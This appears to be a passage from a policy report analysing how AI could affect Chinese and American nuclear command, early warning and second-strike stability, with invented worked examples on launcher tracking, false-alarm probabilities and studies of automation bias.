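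Official Chinese publications offer principles but few operational details, so foreign analysts have had to infer how orders would be given in a nuclear campaign. Wood, Stone and Corbett, in a March 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, conclude that orders would "most likely" go from the Central Military Commission directly to the launch units. This would save time by bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. In their judgement, which Saalman summarises, decisions would come from the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing, and lower command posts could be in hardened bunkers, on vehicles or in aircraft.

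Warnings may take another route, through joint theatre command posts, which also serve conventional operations. Wood and colleagues expect China to collect and analyse data from its sensors there. If they are right about both routes, AI software that a theatre command adopted to sort radar tracks in a conventional war could also shape the nuclear warning that reaches Beijing, even if China never decided to use AI for that purpose.

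Moving from peacetime to a launch involves several human steps. Analysts describe six stages of alert, from day-to-day readiness to the formal launch order. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders are authorised to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the commission. A preparatory order then sends mobile launchers to their sites and gives silo crews their timing.

China also appears to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Special units at each missile base look after the warheads, and brigade personnel would probably fit them to the missiles on site at the three silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times, given his purge of the Rocket Force, the service that operates the land-based missiles. Submarines on patrol may be an exception. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues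 that they carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed it.

Storing warheads separately from missiles protects against a false alarm better than any rule about software, because a missile without a warhead cannot carry out a nuclear strike in response to a mistaken warning. This protection would weaken if China began to keep warheads on its silo missiles in peacetime, which is one reason the dispute over loaded silos matters.

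### Warning satellites and early warning counterstrike

China is building sensors that would allow a faster response to a missile attack. The US Department of Defense reports that China probably added two early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, which Kristensen and colleagues say would bring the likely total to five. These infrared satellites, part of the TJS (or Huoyan-1) series, are in geosynchronous orbit. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China then probably checks the warning with large ground-based phased-array radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away.

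These times are similar to those in Blair's American timetable, but his four minutes include a first assessment of the threat. The Chinese figure covers only sending an alert, and somebody must still judge whether the alert is true. The Pentagon, which is the source of the Chinese figures, qualifies them with "reportedly" and does not make clear whether the three to four minutes run from the launch or from its detection. The Chinese figures do not establish how long the country's leaders would have to decide.

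The Pentagon thinks China is working towards early warning counterstrike, the Chinese version of launch on warning. As evidence, it cites the satellites and radars, and a test in December 2024 in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. It also believes the missiles in the new silos are intended for early warning counterstrike. It judges that China "probably made progress" on the capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

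Kristensen and colleagues accept most of these facts but question the conclusion. Silos, satellites and quick launches would also help China disperse its forces and retaliate promptly after a first strike. Early-warning sensors could also serve a future missile defence. The United States and Russia have long had silo-based missiles and early-warning systems, and both call the combination stabilising.

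An exercise in November 2021 shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Umpires told a Rocket Force launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they stood. This looks like practice for launch on warning, but the Chinese account did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional, and a conventional unit would have the same reason to fire before it was destroyed.

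Alongside these preparations, China maintains its pledge of no first use, and a white paper published in late 2025 repeats that it will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". According to Saalman, the same document calls for better early warning, command and control, and "rapid response". Beijing evidently sees no conflict between these measures and the pledge. They are compatible as long as every warning is correct, because the enemy would already have launched.

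Under early warning counterstrike, if China launched in response to a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first, without having changed its policy or meant to break its no-first-use promise. Its older practice of waiting to absorb an attack before retaliating did not carry this risk. Keeping the promise would now depend on correctly judging whether an attack was real, and many proposals for AI aim to speed up that judgement.

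China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may have other limits. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks that Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from its promise.

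### Reported uses of AI

Saalman based her list of Chinese systems on Chinese technical papers, press reports and industry sources. She overstates this evidence in her summary, where she writes that China "has integrated" AI-enabled functions into the DF-26, hypersonic glide vehicles, radars and bombers. In the chapter itself, she introduces these as the systems with the strongest potential for AI, and she usually writes "may", "would" or "potential".

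The table separates uses for which she documents some AI work from those she only judges likely. "Documented" does not mean that the armed forces use the results of that work.

| Function | Reported work or system | AI documented or judged likely | Connection to nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance | DF-26 strikes on moving ships | Judged likely | Dual-capable missile, but a conventional task |
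| Path prediction for hypersonic gliders | Research at an air force academy | Research documented in a press report | Possible use in missile warning |
| Radar data fusion | Work at a state missile company | Research documented in the Chinese press | Possible use in missile warning |
| Bomber decision aids | H-6N and H-20 | Judged likely | H-6N has a nuclear role |
| Satellite image analysis | Jilin-1 and other satellites | Documented in press reports | Could find an opponent's forces |
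| Uncrewed systems | Drone swarms and underwater vehicles | Orders documented; AI in some named aircraft and missiles only judged likely | Mostly indirect |
| Weapons research | Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics | Documented in publications | Direct, though the studies have other uses too |

Missile guidance is the least well supported of the prominent examples. Saalman argues that pattern recognition would help the DF-26 hit moving ships, presumably by identifying the right vessel as the warhead descends. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence that the missile works this way. Anti-ship strikes are also a conventional mission, so AI developed for them would not necessarily be used in the nuclear version of the missile.

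Warning systems have more trouble predicting the path of a hypersonic glide vehicle than that of an ordinary ballistic missile. Once its engine stops, a ballistic missile follows an arc that a computer can extend to the target, but a glider can turn, so a radar operator has to estimate where it might go next. A model trained on recorded or simulated flights could estimate which turns are likely. The air force's Early Warning Academy has worked on AI of this kind, according to a 2022 newspaper story that Saalman cites. She classes the work as guidance, but given the academy's name, it was more likely meant to track an opponent's gliders than to steer China's own.

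Some gliders on the list may have no nuclear role. Saalman treats the glider on the DF-17 missile as able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues leave the DF-17 out of their nuclear count, because nobody has substantiated the claim that it is dual-capable and the Pentagon has not repeated it since 2022.

As early as 2015, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began working on deep learning for target recognition, smaller neural networks, and sensors that combine data from several radars. A smaller network can run on the limited computers inside a sensor or a missile. Combining radars helps because a false echo on one is unlikely to appear in the same place on the others. Early-warning radars would benefit from both techniques, though Saalman does not show that the company's work reached them.

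The evidence for AI in the bombers is again conjecture. Saalman writes that the H-6N and H-20 "may have some level" of AI, such as automated decision aids and software that merges data from different sensors. She finds no mention of the submarine-launched JL-2 and JL-3 missiles in Chinese discussions of AI.

Satellite imagery is much better documented, and is the only entry on the list for which an official American source supports the press reports. In April 2022 China reportedly put AI on a Jilin-1 observation satellite that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and a month later an AI-equipped satellite is said to have tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The US Department of Defense separately reports that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit, and counts more than 100 Jilin-1 satellites.

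If "precision" has its usual technical meaning, the 95 per cent figure means that one in twenty objects the software flagged was something else. It does not measure how many objects the software missed. An analyst looking for ships can check each result and discard the errors, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that warned of nuclear attack.

Few of China's many uncrewed systems have a clear nuclear connection. In 2020 Chinese military units and space institutes ordered swarm communications, control software, AI-based radar imaging and collision-avoidance sensors for drones. The navy also hired StarTest Marine to map the ocean. The company's products include an underwater vehicle with side-scanning sonar, which could help find an opponent's submarines in a crisis. Saalman sees only the potential for AI in the GJ-11 combat drone and the CJ-10 cruise missile, which may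 be dual-capable. Most of these systems would matter to the nuclear balance because of what they could do to American forces, and would add nothing to China's nuclear command.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, has published research on generative AI, materials, neural networks that reconstruct three-dimensional images of particles, and deep learning that simulates the debris from very fast collisions. American weapons laboratories do similar work. All of these subjects also have uses outside weapons research. Engineers who protect spacecraft, for example, study high-speed debris. Saalman cites no Chinese counterpart to the American strategy for AI in the nuclear stockpile, so it is unclear how far the academy relies on these methods.

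A team of Chinese military researchers has also connected an experimental military AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. By March 2025 the PLA was reportedly using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. Saalman does not link either effort to nuclear command.

### What a paper or a contract can prove

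A technical paper can show that named researchers at a named institution tried a method, and what results they claim. It may also show who paid for the work and what problem they thought worth solving. It cannot establish that the method works outside the laboratory or that any military unit has adopted it. Chinese papers need particular care because many describe American systems. An article in a Chinese military journal about AI in nuclear command may describe what its writers believe the United States is doing.

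A procurement contract is stronger evidence of intent, because a military unit has committed money to a product. But it does not show that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that anyone still uses it. Most of the contracts in Saalman's survey date from 2020 and come from one 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of the buyers belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in April 2024.

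In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force reportedly ordered an AI platform for "early warning" from a company called EverSec. The contract was for detecting threats to computer networks, though in a list of nuclear systems the product's name could be mistaken for missile warning.

The public record cannot rule out that China is putting AI into its nuclear launch system, but it gives no positive reason to believe this either. Any state would probably keep contracts for nuclear command secret, so public tenders would be full of drones and text-processing software even if such a project existed.

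Repetition makes the problem worse. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on China's forces often build on one another's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing. Surveys could easily repeat the 2020 contracts in this way. A reader who saw them in three recent surveys might count three pieces of current evidence, when all three surveys relied on the same orders.

### What Chinese specialists argue

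Official Chinese documents say little about AI and nuclear weapons together. China's 2017 AI development plan mentions nuclear matters only in connection with power plant security, and the November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "relevant weapons systems" without naming nuclear ones. The public debate about AI in NC3 is therefore mostly among academics and military writers.

Some Chinese scholars think that AI could make nuclear forces safer. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that nuclear powers that distrust each other must guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. Saalman also cites Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, who wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable, reducing the chance of misjudging an attack. He thought it could also improve NC3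 and help states verify each other's arsenals under arms-control agreements.

Military writers put more weight on speed. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reviews articles in the PLA's newspaper and in technical journals that recommend AI for command in general. These writers expect AI to combine battlefield information, simulate what an opponent might do and speed up decisions. Yuan finds that Chinese interest in AI for early warning and command extends to the nuclear domain, but most of these articles are about conventional war.

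The objections are mainly about whether the software can be trusted. AI can misjudge a situation when its data are scarce or biased, and an intruder could manipulate it. The Chinese analysts whom Yuan summarises warn that, in the worst case, a bad assessment could lead to pre-emptive nuclear use. They also consider shorter decision times a danger in a nuclear crisis. Lu Chuanying worries that officials would doubt an opaque system in an emergency. If leaders did not believe its warnings, the system would not save them any time.

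Chen and Zhu worried that a country which feared for its ability to retaliate, for instance because of American efforts to track mobile launchers, might rush unsafe AI systems into service. They also suggested remedies that need no AI in the command chain, such as stronger silos and the deception of enemy sensors. These would allow China to wait longer before deciding.

None of these writers is known to speak for the Central Military Commission. Saalman notes that much of their work draws on Western, especially American, research, so a concern that appears in both countries' journals may have originated in only one. The debate shows that Chinese specialists understand the main risks, but not how much they influence the people who build the systems.

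The optimists and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether AI would make warnings more accurate or only faster. Better accuracy would support no first use, because leaders would be less likely to retaliate against an attack that had not happened. But an opponent could not easily verify the improvement. Yuan reports an objection that neither side can reliably predict the outputs or actions of the other's AI. Even a Chinese warning system that performed well might therefore leave American commanders less sure how Beijing would respond in a crisis.

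## Why each side has reasons to adopt AI

A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has more reason to gamble on AI than a state that feels safe. On this basis, Horowitz (2026) predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confidence a nuclear power has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, concedes that nobody can test this prediction yet, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

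On this reasoning, China should be more tempted than the United States to adopt AI, since it has far fewer warheads and noisier submarines. But AI could serve several purposes in a nuclear force, and the United States has the stronger motive for some of them.

### Gaining time to decide

A president would have only about seven minutes to decide, so commanders value any minute that software can save. In Blair's timetable, about nine minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the end of the briefing, and software that halved this time would give the president another four and a half minutes. The saving is limited because software could not speed up the radar confirmation, which has to wait until the missiles fly into view.

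Horowitz thinks a few extra minutes could change how a leader reasons. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, and argues that time pressure pushes people towards the first. Earlier detection would give leaders more time to deliberate, and perhaps to notice a false alarm.

AI in conventional forces could take this time away again. Militaries want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent can respond. A government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly might fear that it would have no time for a considered nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise lower commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz also raises the objection that nuclear war plans already assume conventional fighting has gone badly, so a rapid defeat would not be a new problem for planners. The objection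 is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share a command system, as they may in China's theatre command posts, because a conventional attack could then damage nuclear warning systems.

For now, the United States probably has a stronger incentive than China to gain decision time. It keeps silo missiles ready for prompt launch, whereas China appears to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so deciding a few minutes sooner would hardly affect when China could launch. China's incentive will grow if it loads its new silos and completes its early-warning system. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force colonel whom Su and colleagues quote, claimed in 2020 that China could already react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. That is hard to reconcile with keeping warheads in storage, unless he meant a small number of units on higher alert.

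### Finding the other side's hidden forces

The United States has the stronger reason to look for hidden launchers, because its strategy includes threatening an opponent's nuclear forces. A Chinese planner who intends only to retaliate can aim at cities and bases, which do not move. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, has posted a research topic that treats adversaries' mobile intercontinental missiles as a problem at every step of an attack, from finding the launcher to checking whether a strike destroyed it.

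AI would help most with the early steps. Pattern-recognition software could find likely launchers in drone and satellite images, and other software could combine these sightings with radar data and intercepted signals to follow each launcher as it moves. Horowitz says this could allow tracking in close to real time.

Chinese submarines have to go through known narrow passages to reach the open ocean, and a navy could place sensors there. Software could also suggest where to search. Horowitz cites a 2019 press report on Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that collected ocean data and sought to train software, by trial and reward, to outperform people at tracking. The press report is evidence of a research aim, but it does not establish that the navy can follow a Chinese missile submarine.

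Better tracking would also let conventional weapons destroy mobile launchers, as in Vaddi's example of a loitering weapon. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's article, points out that the attacker would not have to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing could lose part of its deterrent to such an attack while its no-first-use pledge, read literally, still forbade a nuclear response.

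China has its own reasons to invest in tracking, such as finding American carriers and submarines. Its documented work on satellite images would help with this. But carriers are a conventional target, and China would need a far larger arsenal before it could hope to disarm the United States.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much tracking could matter. Suppose a state has N mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker has a chance f of locating any given launcher, and a chance k of destroying a launcher that it has located. The attacker therefore destroys each launcher with probability f·k, and on average:

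Expected surviving launchers = N(1 − f·k)

The last column of the table assumes that the attacker also has a missile defence that stops half of the retaliating missiles.

| Invented case | N | f | k | Surviving launchers | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracking | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 73 | About 37 |
| Strong tracking | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | About 10 |
| Strong tracking, but launchers often move in time | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55 | About 28 |
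| Strong tracking against a force twice as large | 200 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 38 | 19 |

With k at 0.9, the defender loses nine more launchers each time f rises by 0.1, and those nine are a growing share of the surviving force. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 removes about an eighth of the survivors, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 removes about a third. A state might therefore tolerate early improvements in an opponent's tracking but be alarmed by a later one of the same size.

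The formula assumes that every object the attacker finds is a real launcher. If the defender adds 100 convincing decoys and f is 0.9, the attacker finds 180 objects, half of them fake. With only 90 weapons, it aims about 45 at real launchers and destroys about 40. About 60 launchers survive, three times as many as without the decoys.

Movement helps launchers survive. Horowitz points out that an attacker must track many launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they drive away. Excellent satellites would therefore gain an attacker little if its weapons were slow. Each delay lowers k, which is why the third row of the table has so many more survivors than the second.

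An average can also hide correlated errors. A tracking network might find every launcher nine times out of ten and none the other time, because of a software fault or a successful deception. The value of f would still be 0.9 and the expected number of survivors would still be 19, but the attacker would have a one in ten chance of facing all 100 launchers.

The attacker would not know these probabilities. It would have to estimate f from what it observed in peacetime, when the launchers' owner was not trying its hardest to hide them, and then risk its cities on that estimate during a crisis. Even the ten missiles that get through in the worst case could devastate ten cities. Horowitz thinks an attacker who considered how much could go wrong would probably hesitate.

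### Protecting one's own forces

The defender also has doubts, and China has more cause for them than the United States. Chen and Zhu explain the Chinese worry in their 2018 study, summarised in English as Tsinghua University's *Uncertainties* (2020). They argue that AI can cause trouble by weakening the credibility of a country's second-strike capability, even without destroying it.

According to Saalman's summary, Chen and Zhu worry not only about American tracking of mobile launchers but also about uncrewed weapons that can hide and penetrate defences, which would make an attack less risky for whoever owned them. The leaders of the threatened country would then feel pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to restore the balance. They might eventually have to choose between attacking prematurely and losing the war.

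The first part of this argument is persuasive. Leaders act on what they believe, so an American tracking system that works badly could still frighten Beijing if Chinese analysts thought it worked well. The claim that this fear could lead to a first strike is less persuasive in China's case, because China could not destroy enough of the American force to escape devastating retaliation. China would be more likely to build more missiles or move towards launch on warning, and US officials believe it is doing both.

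Ding and Jiang (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on American military AI and strategic stability. They write that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones, which could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. They recommend global rules and cooperation with Washington, but also that China greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces. An American planner could cite that last recommendation to justify the programmes that Ding and Jiang object to. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then seems to confirm the first one's fears.

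Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States, adds to China's worry. Trump ordered the project in January 2025 and in May put its cost at $175 billion. Earlier administrations designed homeland defences mainly against a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump's order also covers attacks from major powers, and calls for interceptors in space that could hit missiles soon after launch. AI would have an obvious role in a defence on that scale, which would need software to track many objects at once and assign interceptors to them within minutes.

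American officials can present the shield as purely protective, and the order also promises to guarantee the US second strike. To Beijing, the shield looks like a threat to China's own second strike. Even if it could never stop a full Chinese attack, it might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, because a fixed number of interceptors can stop a larger share of a smaller salvo. In May 2025, China's foreign ministry said the plan was strongly offensive in nature and would raise the risk of an arms race in space, and urged Washington to abandon it. In a joint statement the same month, China and Russia called it deeply destabilising.

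China's military response is harder to identify. Its November 2025 white paper, as Saalman quotes it, lists "missile penetration", the ability to get warheads past a defence, among the capabilities that its nuclear force needs. This is official evidence that China is concerned about missile defence in general. China began building its silo fields years before Trump announced Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot be the original reason for them, but it may give Beijing a reason to continue.

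The United States has a milder version of the same fear about its submarines. *Supplemental Second-strike* (Christenson, May 2024), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, argued that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could together expose American missile submarines to attack. According to Su and colleagues, it proposed putting intercontinental missiles on road vehicles as a remedy. *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America's ICBMs Road-Mobile* (Peters, 2024), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also recommended road-mobile missiles in case an enemy became able to find the submarines.

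Sensors can also find the proposed trucks, but the trucks would add variety by forcing an enemy to solve two unrelated tracking problems at once. Critics can reply that the existing silos already provide this variety. According to a study summarised in Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security*, the silo force could survive anything short of a massive and precisely coordinated attack. But China's growing arsenal is making such an attack more plausible, and the silos also create the pressure to launch quickly.

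Former officials disagree about how soon the submarines could be in danger. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried", though he would still build the Columbia class. He said that the United States could not count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because AI can detect much fainter signals. Vaddi, on the same programme, did not think submarines would become easy to detect soon, but he said that even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces.

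Horowitz's objections are mostly about hardware. An underwater drone has little room for batteries, must be quiet enough to avoid detection, and cannot easily send messages through water. Monitoring even the known passages would take an enormous number of sensors. McGuire assumes that a sensor has already detected some trace of the submarine and passed it to a computer. Getting sensors close enough to do this, and getting their data out in time, may limit tracking for longer than the software does.

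States could also use AI to keep nuclear weapons out of an enemy's reach. An uncrewed submarine or bomber might stay on patrol for months because it would have no crew to sustain, and Horowitz notes that this could appeal to a country with few nuclear platforms. Russia has claimed to be developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The US Air Force took the opposite course with the B-21 bomber, and in 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he wanted a crew on board, particularly because of the nuclear mission.

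### Keeping command alive after an attack

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. An attacker might therefore target the leadership, which strategists call a decapitation strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case of such a strike.

Most of the accounts that Horowitz reviews agree that if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts still dispute the details and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. On this account, a launch would still have involved the commanders in the field who received the order, but not the leaders who should have made the decision.

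A state that fears decapitation can find it attractive to have a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which could order retaliation after the leaders were dead. An enemy has less to gain from killing the leaders if retaliation will follow anyway, and the leaders can afford to wait when a warning looks doubtful because they no longer have to launch before they die. The risk is that a mistaken detection, together with a breakdown in communications, could produce a launch order that no leader gave. Perimeter didn't need machine learning and a modern version wouldn't either, though a designer might hope that a trained model would better distinguish a real attack from an earthquake or a power failure.

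McGuire argues that Moscow built Perimeter because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order and had a less professional military than Washington. This is a former American official's view of a rival. Geography probably mattered too, because from 1983 US missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

The United States has much less need for such a system. It has a legal line of succession, airborne command posts and submarines that can fire long after an attack, and McGuire says it has planned extensively for decapitation. He argues that removing people from the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". American software already handles some of the steps that follow the decision. Even in the Cold War, the emergency message system automatically delivered the launch order to dispersed commanders once a person had activated it.

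China probably feels this incentive more than the United States, although the evidence for this is all inference. Outsiders do not know who could order retaliation if an attack killed the members of the Central Military Commission. Horowitz adds that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer to have fewer people between themselves and a launch. He thinks Leninist systems such as China's are especially inclined to centralise control. Xi's purge of the Rocket Force suggests that he shares this distrust.

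Yet the same distrust leads China to keep its warheads in storage, and an automatic launch order would achieve little if crews still had to fetch and fit the warheads. China has also long planned to absorb an attack before it retaliates. It can protect its ability to retaliate with buried command posts, spare communication links and a clear order of succession, without needing a machine to decide that the leaders are dead. The case for automation would be stronger if China kept warheads on its silo missiles and came to believe that American weapons could reach Beijing's leaders before they could act.

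### When sensing reassures and hiding improves

Better sensing can also calm a crisis. If American software could reliably show that China's launchers were still in their garrisons, a president who had received an alarming report would have a good reason to wait. The same would be true of a Chinese leader who could see that American bombers were not preparing to fly. But a system good enough to give this reassurance would also be good enough to guide an attack, and the owner of the launchers could not tell which use the other side intended.

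Vaddi could imagine states agreeing, in calmer times, to leave each other's missile submarines alone, but he doubted that the United States would accept such a limit. In peacetime, the United States prefers its rivals to have secure retaliatory forces because rivals with such forces are less nervous. If a nuclear war began, however, it would want to destroy those forces, and it believes it is ahead in finding them.

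The side whose weapons are being hunted will also adapt. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, describes mobile missiles and the systems that look for them as evolving in response to each other. Vaddi expects a similar contest under water, where a navy could use AI to work out how an enemy might detect its submarines and how to avoid detection. Chen and Zhu's remedies also include feeding the enemy's software false inputs and attacking its sensors. Attacking sensors would be much more dangerous than feeding in false inputs, because an opponent whose satellites suddenly went blind might think a nuclear attack had begun.

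The hider starts with an advantage because the attacker needs to find nearly every missile, while the hider needs only a few to survive. Horowitz considers the outcome uncertain and warns that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect. A small nuclear power will probably act before the outcome is clear, because nineteen surviving launchers may be enough to deter an attacker without making their owner feel safe.

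The owner can respond by building more launchers instead of better software. In the invented example, doubling the force doubles the number of survivors, and a state facing strong tracking would need about 384 launchers for as many to survive as once did from a force of 100. Horowitz says in a footnote that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for riskier uses of AI. If so, China's build-up may make it less inclined to automate, and a treaty that capped launchers without limiting the means of tracking them could encourage automation.

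## How AI could mislead the people who decide

Commanders in both countries hope AI will bring them better information sooner, but it could also mislead them. Even if a country kept a promise that people will always make the decision, a president could read the briefing, weigh the options, give the order himself and start a nuclear war because a model had misread a satellite image.

### What an alarm is worth

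Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million such days there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

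Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer. Let p be the chance of attack before the alarm, d the chance of detecting a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one:

Chance of attack, given an alarm = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

| Invented case | Chance of attack before the alarm (p) | False alarms (f) | Chance that the alarm is real |
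|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 91% |
| Crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a large engineering achievement, but an alarm on an ordinary day would still probably be false. A crisis raises the chance that an alarm is real by far more, even with the same system, because an attack is more likely then. If that chance were 91 percent, a leader who retaliated would still have about one chance in eleven of retaliating against an attack that had not happened.

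The last row may be the most realistic. In a crisis both sides move forces, jam signals and put more aircraft in the air, so a trained model would receive inputs unlike those its developers tested. The false-alarm rate they measured in peacetime might be far below the rate in a crisis.

Nobody can measure p, either. Leaders judge it from intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and the news, which software increasingly helps to prepare. If a language model's summaries wrongly persuaded a president that an attack was a thousand times more likely than it was, an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real would seem to have a 91 percent chance, even if the warning system worked as designed. Shanahan worries about this kind of false confidence. He also warns that one model's error could spread to others and grow if people do not catch it.

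### When sensors fail together

A second sensor is the traditional protection against a false alarm. If two sensors each have the invented error rates above and fail independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both report an attack on an ordinary day, the chance that it is real is about 99 percent, up from 1 percent with one sensor.

Now suppose that the two sensors share some software, and that a fault in it causes one in ten of each sensor's false alarms, fooling both sensors at once. The sensors will then give a false alarm together about once in 100,000 days, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9 percent. If the shared fault causes only one in a hundred of the false alarms, the chance is still only about 49 percent. In all these cases, the president would receive the same briefing that two sensors agree.

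AI could lead two warning sensors to give the same false alarm even if one detected heat and the other used radar, as American practice requires. A data-fusion program might process both signals, or developers might train a separate model for each sensor on the same simulated attacks. The program might also use the satellite's report to tell the radar where to look and to accept a fainter echo there, so that the radar's confirmation would partly repeat the satellite's mistake. Similarly, analysts in two offices who put the same question to the same language model could both repeat its mistake.

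The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how much a separate source of evidence can matter. The Oko satellites signalled five American missile launches, apparently because sunlight on high clouds resembled the heat of rocket engines. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad, so an attack seemed possible. Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve many more than five missiles, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

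The decision to retaliate was not Petrov's to make, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But he used his knowledge of how an American attack would probably look, which was not built into Oko. A modern model could include that knowledge if its developers thought of it. It would also need to keep the satellite and radar evidence separate, so that the officer on duty could see that they conflicted.

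### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Petrov doubted his machine, but other officers might not doubt theirs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

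In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the effect of bad advice because they include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and AI background.

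Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This result is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, the 45 percent appears to include people whose first answer was right and who kept it after the AI agreed with them. The researchers say that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

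The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging but does not show how much military training helps. They were also better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the system gives no warning. The stakes were also far lower than for a STRATCOM general advising on a nuclear war, since a student lost nothing by misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft.

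*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least AI background and 16 percent for those with the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them trust AI more than they should.

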